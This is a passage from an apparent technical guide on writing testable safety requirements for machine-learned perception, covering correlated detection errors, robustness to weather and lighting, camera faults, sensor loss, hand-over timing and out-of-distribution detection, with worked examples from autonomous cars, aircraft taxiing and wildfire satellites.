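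- **What period does each probability cover?** The perception budget is per hour, but the limit of 6 × 10⁻¹⁰ covers 143 frames. An hour contains about 2,500 such windows, so the limit would permit 1.5 × 10⁻⁶ failures an hour, more than 300 times the budget.
- **What evidence supports the growth factor?** The paper gives no source for 1.05. Developers could estimate it from the runs of errors in test videos.
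- **Do the assumptions stay the same?** The paper also caps the share of frames without a detection at 0.798. This figure comes from solving P⁹⁴ = 6 × 10⁻¹⁰, which treats the 94 frames as independent, although the accuracy calculation treats frames as linked.
- **Does each threshold add something?** Any detector with a recall of 0.910 and a precision of 0.995 has an accuracy of at least 0.905. A model that meets those two thresholds can't fail the one of 0.889, so the accuracy requirement is redundant.
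- **Do the thresholds enforce the limit behind them?** The recall and precision figures come from a cap of 2.7% on errors. On a road where the markings are always visible, a detector that only just met both would be wrong in 9.4% of frames.
- **Are the units right, and does an average suit the hazard?** If the limit on mean squared error means 0.66 m², it permits a typical error of 0.81 m, which is more than the 0.66 m that perception may have. If it means a root mean square of 0.66 m, a detector could be 1.5 m out in one frame in ten and exact in the rest, and score 0.47 m. Those bad frames could all come in a row.

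### Errors that persist over frames

A frame-level rate does not show the order of the errors, which can determine whether a car crashes. In a scenario from *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025), one car approaches another that has stopped. The moving car's tracking software loses the stopped car after nine missed frames in a row, and five more misses lead to a crash.

Two detectors can both have a recall of 90% but fail in different ways. If the first detector's misses are independent between frames, the probability that it misses a car in all 14 frames of a given run is 0.1¹⁴, or 1 in 100 trillion. If the second misses the same one car in ten in every frame, perhaps because of the car's colour, it would lead to a crash with one stopped car in ten.

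Real detectors fall somewhere between the two, but their misses cluster. *Vehicular Multi-object Tracking with Persistent Detector Failures* (2019) attributes this to lasting features of the object and its surroundings, such as black paint that absorbs a laser sensor's pulses. The cause matters when a writer converts a limit on sequences into a limit on frames. Salay and colleagues accept that position errors caused by rain or snow may be independent from frame to frame. But if the reflectance of an oncoming car causes the errors, they recur in every frame, and multiplying the per-frame error rates gives a far too optimistic result.

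Even a brief gap in detection can be dangerous. In tests from *Failure Analysis of Safety Controllers in Autonomous Vehicles Under Object-Based LiDAR Attacks* (2025), the perception system lost the car ahead for more than 0.4 s during motorway driving, and 27.3% of runs ended in a collision. The collisions happened after the car reappeared. The controller treated it as a new object and began to brake 0.6 s late on average.

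SR1 could allow the same problem. A detector could find the sign in 95% of all frames while missing one sign in 20 in every frame. That is two and a half times the 2% of signs that the car may miss in the illustration above. The wording may mean 95% of the frames for each sign, which would exclude this case, but a developer could easily overlook this reading. A clearer version would require the detector, for at least 98% of signs, to find the sign in 95% of the frames within 80 m and never miss more frames in a row than the tracker can bridge.

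Testers then have to count signs as well as frames. *Zephyron* plans to do this by measuring recall over encounters with an object, and it also plans to define what counts as a timely detection before testing begins. Testers also need a rule for isolated misses. *Checklist to Define the Identification of TP, FP, and FN Object Detections* (2023) allows them to disregard a single missed frame if they can prove that it is irrelevant to the driving task.

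### From an aviation safety objective to recall

Pai derives a recall threshold for the aircraft that warns its pilots about No Entry signs. The safety assessment classes a missing alert as a minor failure because the pilots also look for signs. It allows a probability of 4 × 10⁻⁴ per flight that missed signs cause a failure. An average flight encounters two signs, so Pai halves the figure to 2 × 10⁻⁴, or 1 in 5,000, for each taxi operation.

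At its top taxiing speed of 15.4 m/s, the aircraft travels 46 m during the 3 s that a pilot needs to react, and another 20 m while braking at 6 m/s². The system must detect signs from up to 85 m away, which leaves a window of about 19 m, or 1.2 s, to collect its 12 images.

The component confirms a sign if the network detects it in at least 6 of the 12 images, so it fails after 7 or more misses. If the network misses each image independently with probability p, the probability of failure is

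Pr(failure) = Σ C(12, i) · pⁱ · (1 − p)¹²⁻ⁱ, summed from i = 7 to 12,

where C(12, i) is the number of ways to choose which i images the network misses. This equals the objective of 2 × 10⁻⁴ when p is about 0.124. Pai leaves a margin by setting p at 0.1, which makes the failure probability about 5 × 10⁻⁵, and so requires a recall of at least 0.9.

This derivation is much easier to check than the lane-detection one. Its numbers would be right if the misses were independent, but they are not, because consecutive images show almost the same scene. If each miss lasted for the whole window, a recall of 0.9 would mean missing 1 sign in 10, which is 500 times the objective. Pai accepts that the images are correlated, but argues that the independence assumption serves only to set the requirements, and that testers must verify all of them on realistic image sequences. This defence is reasonable as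 long as the testers check the objective for whole signs rather than only recall on separate images.

One of the other requirements limits the share of missed images in a window to 0.187, which permits two misses out of 12. This limit needs correcting because the component can tolerate six misses, and a network with exactly the required recall and independent misses would exceed two in about 11% of windows. Pai also leaves false detections for later work, and acknowledges that omitting them makes the requirements too optimistic.

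Hawkins and colleagues name two common ways to validate ML safety requirements. Domain experts can review them, or engineers can simulate a system that meets them. If engineers gave the network in the simulation a recall of 0.9 and scattered its misses at random, the aircraft would meet its objective, because random misses rarely fill half a window. They should also simulate the worst networks that the requirement permits, including one that misses every image of one sign in ten. With that network, the aircraft would fail its objective, and the engineers would learn that they need to limit missed signs as well as missed images.

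## Writing robustness requirements for weather, lighting and other variation

If a network misses every image of one sign in ten, the cause is probably a condition such as fog or a branch in front of the sign. To write a robustness requirement for such conditions, engineers list the features that can vary, set a range for each, decide which combinations of values the requirement covers, and state what the model must achieve for those combinations.

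### Finding the dimensions of variation

Each feature that varies is a dimension of variation. In AMLAS, Hawkins and colleagues suggest looking for these dimensions in the domain itself, in outside influences such as weather or the limits of a sensor, and in what engineers already know about how the technology fails. For the crossing detector's domain, Gauerhof and colleagues list the ages, sizes, gaits and poses of pedestrians, and how many people are crossing. As an example of a known failure, they warn that complex models can rely too heavily on features that hardly vary in the training data. If nearly all the pedestrians in that data are upright adults, posture and height belong on the list of dimensions.

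A checklist makes it harder to overlook a source of variation. In *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System*, Hu, Salay and colleagues (2022) used CV-HAZOP, a checklist of 1,470 entries on how interference with the light, air, object, camera or algorithm can disrupt computer vision. They kept the 954 entries that a change to a single image could represent, then examined 50 image-altering functions from two software libraries. Of these, 45 matched the checklist and 31 could vary the effect continuously. Keeping one function per checklist entry left eight, including frost, brightness and defocus blur.

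This order of work suits an experiment better than a safety requirement, because a hazard that nobody has written a function for drops off the list. A requirement writer should keep these hazards on the list and mark them as having no test.

### Rewriting "all lighting conditions"

One example requirement in AMLAS is that the component "shall perform as required in the defined range of lighting conditions". This is acceptable if someone does define the range. It is easy to write instead that the model "shall perform in all lighting conditions", which no test could ever confirm. Almost every word needs replacing:

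| Wording | Problem | Replacement |
|---|---|---|
| "perform" | No measure or threshold | Find at least 93% of pedestrians on or near the crossing from 50 m |
| "all" | Includes total darkness | From 400 to 100,000 lux |
| "lighting" | Mixes brightness with direction | Illuminance, and the angle between the sun and the camera's line of sight |
| "conditions" | Allows good results in one to hide bad results in another | Each combination separately |

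A testable version, with illustrative numbers, would be:

*When the car is 50 m from a crossing, the model shall find at least 93% of the pedestrians on or near it in each of nine conditions. These combine three bands of illuminance (400–2,000, 2,000–20,000 and 20,000–100,000 lux) with three positions of the sun (under 30° from the camera's line of sight, 30–60° from it, and further away or behind cloud).*

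The lower limit is roughly the light at a clear sunrise and the upper limit is full summer sun. This range suits a car that drives itself only in daylight. A tester can measure the light at a crossing with a light meter, collect images for the nine slices and score each slice. The limits on false detections and position error need the same treatment.

### The stop-sign table

Paterson and colleagues wrote a robustness requirement, MLR2, for their stop-sign detector. It extends MLR1, which sets a minimum mean average precision of 0.90, to all "the features and ranges of variability" in a table. The first two columns below give the values from that table, and the third adds what a tester would need to know.

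| Feature | Values in MLR2 | Missing detail |
|---|---|---|
| Rain | None, low, medium, high | Millimetres per hour at each level |
| Fog | None, low, medium, high | Visibility in metres |
| Glare angle | None, 0, 30, 60 | Bands instead of single angles |
| Ambient light | Normal, bright, dark | Illuminance in lux |
| Obscuration | None, 10%, 50% | What hides the sign, and which part of it |
| Damage | None, minor, severe | Photographs showing where each level begins |

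Paterson and colleagues have domain experts set the ranges to cover what the car is likely to meet. Two experts can agree on "high fog" and still imagine very different roads. By the usual definition, visibility is the distance over which fog reduces a beam of light to 5% of its strength, and the contrast of a distant object fades at about the same rate. At a visibility of V metres, a sign 80 m away therefore keeps this share of its contrast:

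0.05^(80/V)

The contrast is 79% at a visibility of 1,000 m, 30% at 200 m and 9% at 100 m. An expert who takes "high fog" to mean a visibility of 100 m is requiring the model to work with less than a third of the contrast it would have at 200 m.

Test results also need to be tied to real conditions. In an illustrative test, Paterson and colleagues add artificial fog to images, and the detector's performance falls below 0.90 once the fog exceeds 0.5 on the software's scale. They would accept this result if fog in normal operation stays below 0.5. Checking that requires measuring what visibility corresponds to 0.5.

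### Which combinations count

The table gives 4 × 4 × 4 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 1,728 combinations, and it is not clear how many of them MLR2 covers. Paterson and colleagues plan to evaluate the model "as each of the features" varies. If testers change one feature at a time from a clear, normal scene, they need only 16 conditions, including the normal scene. But the matching data requirement calls for samples of "each viable combination". A model can work in fog and in darkness yet fail on a foggy night, so MLR2 should specify whether it covers every viable combination or only changes to one feature at a time.

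There are several ways to shorten the list:

| Method | Conditions left | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Drop values outside the ODD, such as "dark" for a daylight car | 1,152 | Darkness inside the ODD, as in a tunnel |
| Drop combinations that cannot occur, such as glare in high rain or high fog | 1,161 | Low sun during a heavy shower |
| Combine features only within weather, lighting and surroundings | 35 | Fog in the dark |
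| Cover every pair of values | 16 to 25 | Failures that need three features at once |
| Change one feature at a time | 16 | All interactions |

The first method depends on judging which variations are relevant. Shahbeigi and colleagues ask experts which camera faults matter, and leave out faults that affect only the frame rate or drop whole frames, because these do not alter the content of an image. That is reasonable for a model that processes single images, but the car still has to cope with missing frames, so those faults need a requirement elsewhere.

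Dependencies between features can rule out more combinations. Shahbeigi and colleagues use them to cut one group of camera faults from 144 combinations to 108. A combination is safe to remove only if it is impossible. For example, they note that lens scratches and obstructions often occur together, but a lens can be scratched with nothing in front of it. The glare rule in the table above is also too strict, since the sun sometimes shines through heavy rain.

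They also combine states only within each type of fault. Applied to MLR2, this approach would test rain with fog, glare with ambient light, and obscuration with damage, while everything else stayed normal. It suits features that interact mainly within their group. However, fog and darkness both reduce contrast, and this approach would not test them together because they would be in different groups.

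Pairwise coverage requires each value of each feature to appear at least once with each value of every other feature. Rain and fog alone form 16 pairs of values, so at least 16 conditions are needed. A standard design covers all the pairs for six features with up to five values each in 25 conditions, so 25 are always enough. But 25 conditions cannot cover every combination of three features. Fog, obscuration and ambient light have 4 × 3 × 3 = 36 combinations, so at least 11 are left out. One of these could be fog with a partly hidden sign in low light, which Paterson and colleagues single out as a hard case and add to their verification data. Testers who use pairwise coverage should likewise add the combinations that experts worry about most.

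Some of these methods should shorten only the list of tests, not the requirement. If a requirement applied to just 25 conditions, a model could fail in the other 1,703 and still meet it. It is reasonable to narrow a requirement because some combinations are irrelevant or impossible, but not because testers can collect only a limited number of images. The requirement should therefore cover every combination that can occur in the ODD, and testers should explain in the test plan which ones they sample.

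### Floors, drops and ratios

The writer must also say how well the model has to do in each condition. MLR2 sets an absolute floor of 0.90. The alternatives are to limit the drop from the score in clear weather, or to set a minimum for the ratio of the two scores. The choice can reverse the verdict on a model:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Score in clear weather | 0.98 | 0.80 |
| Score in fog | 0.90 | 0.79 |
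| Floor: at least 0.90 | Pass | Fail |
| Drop: at most 0.05 | Fail (0.08) | Pass (0.01) |
| Ratio: at least 0.95 | Fail (0.92) | Pass (0.99) |

Model B is worse in both kinds of weather. If the scores are recall, it misses 210 of every 1,000 pedestrians in fog, compared with 100 for model A. But it passes the limits on the drop and the ratio because its clear-weather score was lower to begin with. A developer could meet either limit by making a model worse in clear weather.

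When scores are near 1, a ratio can also stay high despite a large increase in errors. A model whose recall falls from 0.999 to 0.95 has a ratio of 0.951 and passes, although it now misses 50 times as many pedestrians.

As with Freiesleben and Grote's definition, the floor should decide whether the model is acceptable, and the drop can only serve as a warning. The drop is most useful when developers score the same images with and without added fog. If the images are easier than real traffic, both scores will be too high, but a large drop can still reveal a weakness in a model that meets the floor.

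The floor can apply at different distances in different weather. A car that slows to 70% of its speed in fog needs only about half the braking distance, so the writer could keep the floor at 0.90 but apply it closer to the sign. The writer would then need to add a separate requirement that the car slow down in fog.

### Tolerances based on human perception

Paterson and colleagues also want the detector to spot stop signs in fog at least as well as a highly competent human driver. This is a different standard from 0.90, and testing the detector against it requires first measuring how well such a driver spots the signs in fog.

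Hu and colleagues propose a way to do this. Their principle is that a change which does not affect a person's decision should not affect the model's either. They first need a common scale, because the same setting can have different effects on different images. Brightening a dark photograph makes objects easier to see, but brightening a pale one hides them. They use Visual Information Fidelity (VIF), a measure of how much of an image's visual information survives a change, and define the visual change as

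Δv = 1 − VIF,

with Δv set to 0 if the change is invisible or improves the image. A value of 1 means that no visual information is left.

About 2,000 people then looked at images for a fifth of a second each and said whether they showed a car. For each of the eight kinds of change, Hu and colleagues found the value of Δv at which people began to do significantly worse than on the original images. For frost it was 0.84, so the model's accuracy on images with frost up to that value must be at least as high as on the originals. A second requirement, for consistency, is that frost up to a Δv of 0.91 must not make the model change its answers more often than a barely visible change does. Testing this doesn't require labelled images, but a model that is consistently wrong can pass.

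None of the 13 models tested met the requirements with 95% confidence, but some came very close. With frost, the accuracy of ResNet50, a widely used model, fell from 99.57% to 99.07%. The model failed because the rule permits no drop, though it would easily have met a floor of 93%. The rule also averages over the whole range, so good results in light frost can make up for bad ones in heavy frost. The human limit is therefore more useful for deciding how much frost a requirement should cover than for deciding how well the model must perform in it.

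Even then, a limit measured with one camera may be wrong for another. On a second set of images with much lower resolution, the frost limit was 0.61 instead of 0.84. A driver approaching a crossing also has far longer to look than the fifth of a second allowed in the experiment, and could probably cope with more frost than the results suggest.

Shen, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing Visually-Continuous Corruption Robustness of Neural Networks Relative to Human Performance*, extended the work to 14 kinds of change and 7,718 participants. They plot accuracy against Δv all the way from 0 to 1, for people and for models. No model matched people over the whole range. They summarise the comparison as

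HMRI = 1 − (average human lead over the model) / (average human accuracy),

where HMRI stands for Human-Relative Model Robustness Index, and the lead counts as zero wherever the model does better. Suppose people are right 90% of the time throughout, while a model is right 95% of the time in the milder half of the range and 60% in the more severe half. The average lead is 0.5 × 0.30 = 0.15, so the index is 1 − 0.15/0.90 = 0.83. The model gets no credit for beating people on the easy images, which is an advantage over a simple ratio of averages. But the index alone doesn't reveal the 60%, so a safety requirement should set a floor at each level of the curve.

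Both studies depend on VIF, which Shen and colleagues say limits them to changes in pixel values. The studies therefore cannot use it to set a tolerance for a tilted camera. Other measures of image quality may not solve the problem, since *Assessing invariance to affine transformations in image quality metrics* (2024) tested several on shifts, rotations and colour changes and found that none behaved like human vision.

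A model that is as accurate as people can still make different mistakes. According to *Are Deep Neural Networks Adequate Behavioural Models of Human Visual Perception?* (2023), 90 people largely agreed on which images were hard, but even the best of 52 models agreed with people only about half as well as people agreed with one another. A detector could therefore match drivers' average accuracy and miss a pedestrian whom any driver would see.

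Where experiments with people are too expensive, experts can use their judgement to set the range of variation. *VerifIoU* (2024), a paper on finding runways in images taken from an aircraft, requires that correct behaviour should not degrade under any change that experts consider plausible. It defines correct behaviour as locating the runway and drawing a tight box around it. The experts have to agree on which changes are plausible and how loose the box may become.

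### The wildfire satellites

The ACTIONS project applied AMLAS to a very different system, a group of eight small satellites that would look for wildfires in Oregon. A model on board marks any fire in an image, and the satellite sends a short text alert to the ground. Hawkins, Picardi and colleagues (2023), in *Creating a Safety Assurance Case for a Machine Learned Satellite-Based Wildfire Detection*, set three performance requirements. The model must mark no point 6 or more pixels outside the real fire, find 95% of fires, and raise no more than 52 false alarms a month. The single robustness requirement, MLSR4, reads "ML performance requirements shall be satisfied for all data across the range of classes", which a table sets out:

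| Dimension | In scope | Out of scope |
|---|---|---|
| Land type | Temperate rainforest, agricultural, urban, industrial, grassland | Desert, sea |
| Fire size | Three bands, from 30 × 30 m upwards | Smaller fires |
| Fire intensity | Medium, high | Low |
| Cloud | None, and four bands of cover | – |
| Time of day | 7–9 am, 12–2 pm, 4–6 pm | Night |
| Season | All four | – |

Marking values as out of scope reduces the number of combinations from 6,720 to 1,800. The bands for cloud and fire size also make this table easier to test than the one for stop signs, but no time-of-day class includes 10 in the morning. Excluding small fires may be unavoidable when a pixel is 30 m wide. However, every wildfire starts small, and the system is supposed to alert the emergency services within three hours of the start, so something other than the model has to cover small fires.

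The limit on false alarms is a monthly total, so it doesn't work with MLSR4. Any one month has 75 combinations of land type, cloud and time of day. If the model could raise 52 false alarms in each combination, the fire service might receive 3,900 that month. A limit that must hold in every condition should be a rate, such as false alarms per 1,000 images, with the monthly total as a separate requirement.

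The verification team varied only land type, fire size and cloud, and did not use the bands in the table. Its small fires were less than 30 m long, which MLSR4 excludes, and its large ones were more than 100 m long, so it tested no fires in the two middle bands. Separating the results by land type was still useful, because every urban image failed, with many false detections, while only one other image failed. Hawkins and colleagues concluded that the safety case should record urban areas as a limitation. This is the right response to the evidence, but it means that fires in the areas where most people live have to be detected by other means.

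### From robustness requirements to data requirements

A model is unlikely to handle conditions missing from its training data, so engineers write a data requirement for each dimension of variation. Gauerhof and colleagues derived five data requirements from the robustness requirements for the crossing detector. The data must include a "sufficient range" of environmental factors, pedestrians, distances from the crossing, levels of occlusion and effects of system failures. None of the five requirements includes a number, so two reviewers could disagree about whether the same data complies.

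A more precise version of the lighting requirement above might ask for at least 500 images in each of the nine conditions, from at least 20 crossings. The images for each condition should also include every type of road in the ODD, so that a low score in low sun cannot be due only to the streets where those images were taken.

Somebody also has to record the conditions in each image. Paterson and colleagues do this with a table that lists the level of conditions such as rain, fog and glare for every sample. They found from the table that they had too few images with heavy rain, and added synthetic ones. Synthetic images are often the only practical option, since even 100 images for each of the 1,728 combinations would come to 172,800. But software that draws rain on a dry scene may leave out the spray from other cars or the reflections on a wet road. The developers should keep some real images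 of heavy rain for testing, or they may only show that the model can handle simulated rain.

The wildfire project required a suitable distribution of samples across combinations of all the classes in scope. Its review of the data covered land type, season, cloud and fire size, but not time of day. Most of the images came from the Landsat 8 satellite, which crosses the equator at about 10 am local time on every daytime pass, so the satellite's archive has hardly any images for the early morning and late afternoon classes. If the engineers had counted the images in each class before training, they would have found this gap while they could still look for another source or take those hours out of scope.

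## Writing requirements for sensor failure and unfamiliar inputs

A damaged camera, like fog, changes the images a model receives, but some faults remove so much information that no model could meet its usual thresholds. RQ3 requires the crossing detector to perform as specified despite defined component failures. It can realistically do so with a lightly scratched lens, but not when the camera has gone black. For each fault, the writer therefore has to choose one of three requirements: keep performing as usual, perform at a stated lower level, or detect the problem and hand over to a fallback.

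### Fail-operational, fail-degraded and fail-safe

Car engineers have names for these demands but use them inconsistently. *A Taxonomy to Unify Fault Tolerance Regimes for Automotive Systems* (Stolte, Ackermann and colleagues, 2021) compares the definitions in use and proposes a clearer set. The proposed definitions rely on the ideas of nominal performance, which is what engineers expect of the system when it has no faults, and a safe state, in which the system poses no unreasonable risk.

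| Behaviour with a given fault | Does the system still do its job? | Performance | Safe state? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fail-operational | Yes | At least nominal | Yes |
| Fail-degraded | Yes | Below nominal | Yes |
| Fail-safe | No | – | Yes |
| Fail-unsafe | Perhaps | – | No |

One fault can have different labels at different levels of a system. In an example from Stolte and colleagues, two electric motors turn a car's steering rack. When one fails, it stops applying torque, so that motor is fail-safe. If the other motor can supply all the torque the car needs, the steering system is fail-operational. If it supplies less, but enough to drive safely, the system is fail-degraded. Similarly, a camera can shut down while a lidar, which measures distances with laser pulses, keeps the car's perception working.

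A label also applies only to a particular combination of faults. Stolte and colleagues note that a single combination nobody has provided for invalidates a claim about the whole system. A requirement should therefore name the faults and state which may occur together.

A hand-over also needs to end in a safe state. Standards use the term "minimal risk condition" for the state a vehicle reaches when it cannot complete a trip, for example after pulling over. Stolte and colleagues point out that this condition may still be too risky to count as safe. Stopping on a hard shoulder may be acceptable, but stopping in the only lane of a tunnel is not.

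### Choosing a demand

The choice depends first on how much information the fault leaves in the input. If a person could still find distant pedestrians in the images, it is reasonable to require full performance. If only nearby pedestrians are visible, a lower level may be enough, provided the car slows down. If the images are useless, the car can only hand over control.

How often a fault occurs also matters. Dirt on a lens is common, and few people would use a car that stopped driving itself whenever mud splashed the lens, so it is worth making the model tolerate some dirt. Handing over to the driver suits rare faults better, but only if there is time. Suppose a component needs 1 s to recognise that its camera has failed and 0.5 s to alert the driver, who takes 3 s to respond. At 60 km/h, the car travels 75 m in that time. If the camera fails 50 m from the crossing, the car passes it before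 the driver takes over. If the car instead brakes by itself as soon as the component recognises the fault, it has 33 m left, which is more than the 25 m it needs at the braking rate that Gauerhof and colleagues assume.

Each demand places different duties on the model, the component and the system:

| Demand | Model | Component | System |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual performance | Meet the usual thresholds on inputs with the fault | Repair the input if the model can't cope with it | Have the fault fixed before it gets worse |
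| Lower performance | Meet a lower, stated threshold | Report the fault and the level that now applies | Slow down or leave more room |
| Hand-over | Usually nothing | Detect the fault within a stated time | Reach a safe state without the model |

Robustness requirements can easily demand too much of the model itself. *Repair Before You Fuse* (2026) adds repair modules to an existing model that combines camera and lidar data, without changing the model's own parts. The modules can improve results on two corrupted driving datasets. A requirement that the original model be robust would have ruled out this solution, but a requirement on the component allows it.

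### The camera fault grids

Shahbeigi and colleagues, in their July 2025 paper on camera faults, propose a systematic way to list the faults. They start from an earlier list of thirty "noise factors" that can degrade a camera's output. Experts select the relevant factors, give each one two or three states (such as normal, low and high) and note which factors depend on each other. Combining the states within each group, and removing combinations that the dependencies rule out, produces five grids:

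| Group | Factors, with the number of states | Situations |
|---|---|---|
| Piece-to-piece variation | Alignment (2), fabrication (3), lens shape and purity (3), dark current (2), image signal processing (2) | 72 |
| Change over time | Ageing electronics (2), lens degradation (3), vibration of the mounting (2), pollutants inside the camera (3) | 36 |
| Usage | Misplaced sensor (2), vehicle impact (2), contaminants (2), obstructions (3), lens scratches (3), vehicle dynamic settings (2) | 108 |
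| Environment | Sensor saturation (2), extreme temperature (3), low light (2) | 12 |
| System interaction | Malicious attacks (2), windscreen distortion (3), power supply (2), electromagnetic interference (2) | 24 |

Each row of a grid becomes a POD in which the component must meet its performance requirement. The five grids have 252 rows in total. Combining every row of each grid with every row of the others would give 72 × 36 × 108 × 12 × 24, or about 80.6 million situations, and testing each for one second would take about two and a half years.

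Keeping the groups separate avoids this but misses combinations across groups, such as a scratched lens in low light, as with fog and darkness. The grids also can't represent one of the paper's own dependencies, that vibration of the mounting tends to occur with a misplaced sensor, because vibration is in the group for change over time and misplacement is in the group for usage.

Another way to shorten the list is to limit how many faults each situation can include. According to Stolte and colleagues, car engineers regularly assume one fault at a time. The 22 factors in the grids have 30 abnormal states, so this assumption leaves 30 situations plus the normal one. Allowing any two factors to be abnormal adds 427 more, including the scratched lens in low light, which brings the total to 458. The pairs are worth including because scratches and ageing last for years and are therefore likely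 to overlap with other faults.

The proposal comes from a position paper with no experiment, and the paper's expert judgements only illustrate how the process would work. The usage group's total of 108 rows apparently comes from enforcing only one of its three dependencies, that an impact also displaces the sensor. Enforcing all three in the same way would leave 70 rows. Keeping the extra rows is safer, but anyone applying the process would have to explain that choice in the safety case.

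The definitions of the states are a bigger problem because they depend on the model. A "low" scratch is one that AI perception can tolerate, and a "high" one impairs object detection. A requirement to detect pedestrians as usual despite a "high" scratch would therefore contradict itself, and the same scratch could be reclassified from high to low if the model improved. Engineers should define the states by something they can measure without the model, such as the loss of contrast on a test chart.

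The grids also need a column stating the requirement for each row. The last row of the usage grid describes a camera that is misplaced after an impact and has contaminants, a heavy obstruction and deep scratches. No model is likely to find pedestrians 50 m away with that camera, so the requirement for that row should be a hand-over. A row with one light scratch could keep the usual threshold.

### Slow and missing frames

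Shahbeigi and colleagues exclude faults that affect only the frame rate or drop whole frames. This makes sense for a model that processes one image at a time, since it does not run when no image arrives, but a requirement on the component must cover these faults. Under RQ1.1, the detector may miss an object in no more than 1 in 5 frames. If the camera drops one frame in four and the model finds a pedestrian in 80% of the frames it receives, the next component gets a detection for only 60% of the frames it expects. The share of misses doubles from 20% to 40%, although the model's own score is unchanged.

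Timing faults can also change the input of a model that combines sensors. In *SB-BEVFusion*, Essl, Moscati and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of these faults on nuScenes, a public set of driving scenes from Boston and Singapore recorded with six cameras and a lidar. They scored models by the nuScenes Detection Score (NDS), which runs from 0 to 1 and combines mean average precision with other measures, such as position error. The well-known BEVFusion model scored 0.70 on clean data. When the camera and lidar data were out of step, its score fell to 0.63, 0.54 and 0.47 at three levels of severity. Fog in the camera images did less harm at the two milder levels, reducing the score to 0.65 and 0.60.

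The component's requirements should therefore include a minimum frame rate, a maximum gap between frames and a maximum time difference between sensors. The system needs to detect when any of these limits is broken. It should also check that the images are new, because a camera that keeps sending its last image gives the model a clear but outdated view of the scene.

### Measured effects of losing a sensor

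Essl and colleagues also removed the cameras or the lidar completely. They compared BEVFusion with UniBEV, an earlier design meant to cope with missing sensors, and with their own SB-BEVFusion. Its training mixes examples that have both kinds of sensor with examples that have only one. The table shows mean average precision over ten types of object in 150 scenes:

| Working sensors | BEVFusion | UniBEV | SB-BEVFusion |
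|---|---|---|---|
| Cameras and lidar | 0.669 | 0.642 | 0.674 |
| Lidar only | 0.564 | 0.582 | 0.645 |
| Cameras only | 0.011 | 0.350 | 0.200 |

Without lidar, BEVFusion detects almost nothing, even with all six cameras working. Tests on corrupted data would not have revealed this, because the three models have nearly the same average NDS, between 0.52 and 0.54, over 15 test conditions with fog, blur, fewer laser beams or misaligned sensors. The loss of a whole sensor therefore needs its own requirement and test.

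The table also shows that the label for a fault depends on the threshold. If the car needs a mean average precision of 0.55, all three models are fail-operational when the cameras fail. If it needs 0.60, only SB-BEVFusion is fail-operational, and the other two are at best fail-degraded.

Other recent results confirm that training can help, but most are hard to use in a safety argument. *MambaFusion* (2026) describes a model trained with sensors randomly missing, which kept 85.2% of its mean average precision without cameras and 67.3% without lidar. The paper concludes that this preserves "essential safety margins", but supporting that claim would require a threshold derived from a hazard.

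*DepthFusion* (2025) reports an average loss of 6.68 percentage points of mean average precision over many kinds of corruption, including lost data and misaligned sensors. Weather and changes to the objects lowered precision by less than 3 points, so some of the other kinds must have lowered it by more than the average. A requirement should set a minimum for each kind of corruption.

In *Reliability-Driven LiDAR-Camera Fusion for Robust 3D Object Detection* (2025), a model still scored 68.3% with the front camera's image missing, and 67.8% when half the pixels of each object were masked. If this score covers objects on all sides of the car, as is usual for such data, it can stay high while the model misses people straight ahead. A test for the crossing requirement should therefore count only objects in front of the car. The paper also found that camera faults did less harm than lidar faults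 because models of this kind rely mainly on lidar, so this finding doesn't apply to a car that has only cameras.

### Handing over in time

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) is a driver assistance system that relies on cameras alone. It includes software meant to detect poor camera visibility and warn the driver. *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), from the US road safety regulator NHTSA, covers nine crashes, one of them fatal, in conditions such as glare and airborne dust. In the crashes NHTSA reviewed, the software failed to detect common conditions that impaired the cameras, or gave no alert until immediately before the crash. Tesla's own analysis found that a later update might have affected three of the nine crashes. NHTSA was still investigating in July 2026.

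For anyone writing a hand-over requirement, the regulator's questions are as useful as its findings. NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026) asks Tesla which conditions the system recognises and drives through, which it recognises and hands over in, and which it cannot recognise. For each kind of hand-over, it asks for several times, which a requirement could limit as follows:

| Interval | Limit to set |
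|---|---|
| From the condition coming into view to recognition | Maximum |
| From recognition to the decision to continue or disengage | Maximum |
| From recognition to the driver's alert | Maximum |
| From the alert to disengagement | Minimum |

The requirement should also specify whether the car brakes or steers as it disengages, another question in the letter. These limits don't help with a condition the system can't recognise. For such a condition, engineers have to add another sensor or keep the car out of places where it occurs.

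### Out-of-distribution detection as a requirement

A list of faults covers only what engineers have foreseen. Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection flags inputs at run time that are too different from the training data for the model's output to be relied on. It can flag the effects of an unlisted sensor fault or an object that was absent from the training data.

Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, advise writers to set a false alarm rate at a given detection rate, rather than ask for "a robust OOD detector". They also show why writers must specify which inputs to flag. For a European car's sign detector, a Chinese sign is outside the operational design domain (ODD), while a rare European sign is inside the ODD but scarce in the training data. The model may also have failed to learn a sign that was in its training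 data, and comparing the input with that data may not reveal the problem.

Sensor failure and unfamiliar inputs need different monitors. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* distinguishes operational design domain (ODD) monitors from out-of-distribution (OOD) monitors. ODD monitors check the operating conditions, often with other sensors, while OOD monitors compare the input with the training data. Out-of-model-scope monitors check the model's internal values or output for signs of error. A requirement should state which of these checks it covers.

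False alarms need a limit per hour as well as per image. At 30 frames a second, a detector that wrongly flags 5% of frames raises 5,400 false alarms an hour, so the component must combine frames before it alerts anyone. With illustrative numbers, a requirement might read:

*Within the ODD, the component shall raise no more than one false alert in 10 hours of driving. When any of the listed unfamiliar conditions begins, it shall alert the car within 0.5 s in at least 95% of test drives.*

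The 95% applies only to the conditions listed in the second sentence and is not an estimate for all unfamiliar inputs. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) recommends a separate novelty detector for each ML component, but describes the data for one as paradoxical. Once engineers have collected novel inputs, they usually want to train the model on them, and then the inputs are no longer novel. Engineers can hold some back for testing, but the result is valid only if future novel inputs resemble the ones held back, which nobody can check before deployment.

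OOD detection and robustness requirements can't replace each other. A robustness requirement covers only the changes it names, and flagging a foggy image doesn't help a car find the pedestrian in it. The car still needs a fallback when an image is flagged, and it will use that fallback often if fog is common. The detector also has to be consistent with the robustness requirement. If the model must work in fog down to a visibility of 200 m, the detector should accept foggy images with visibility of 200 m or more.

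### How well detection works

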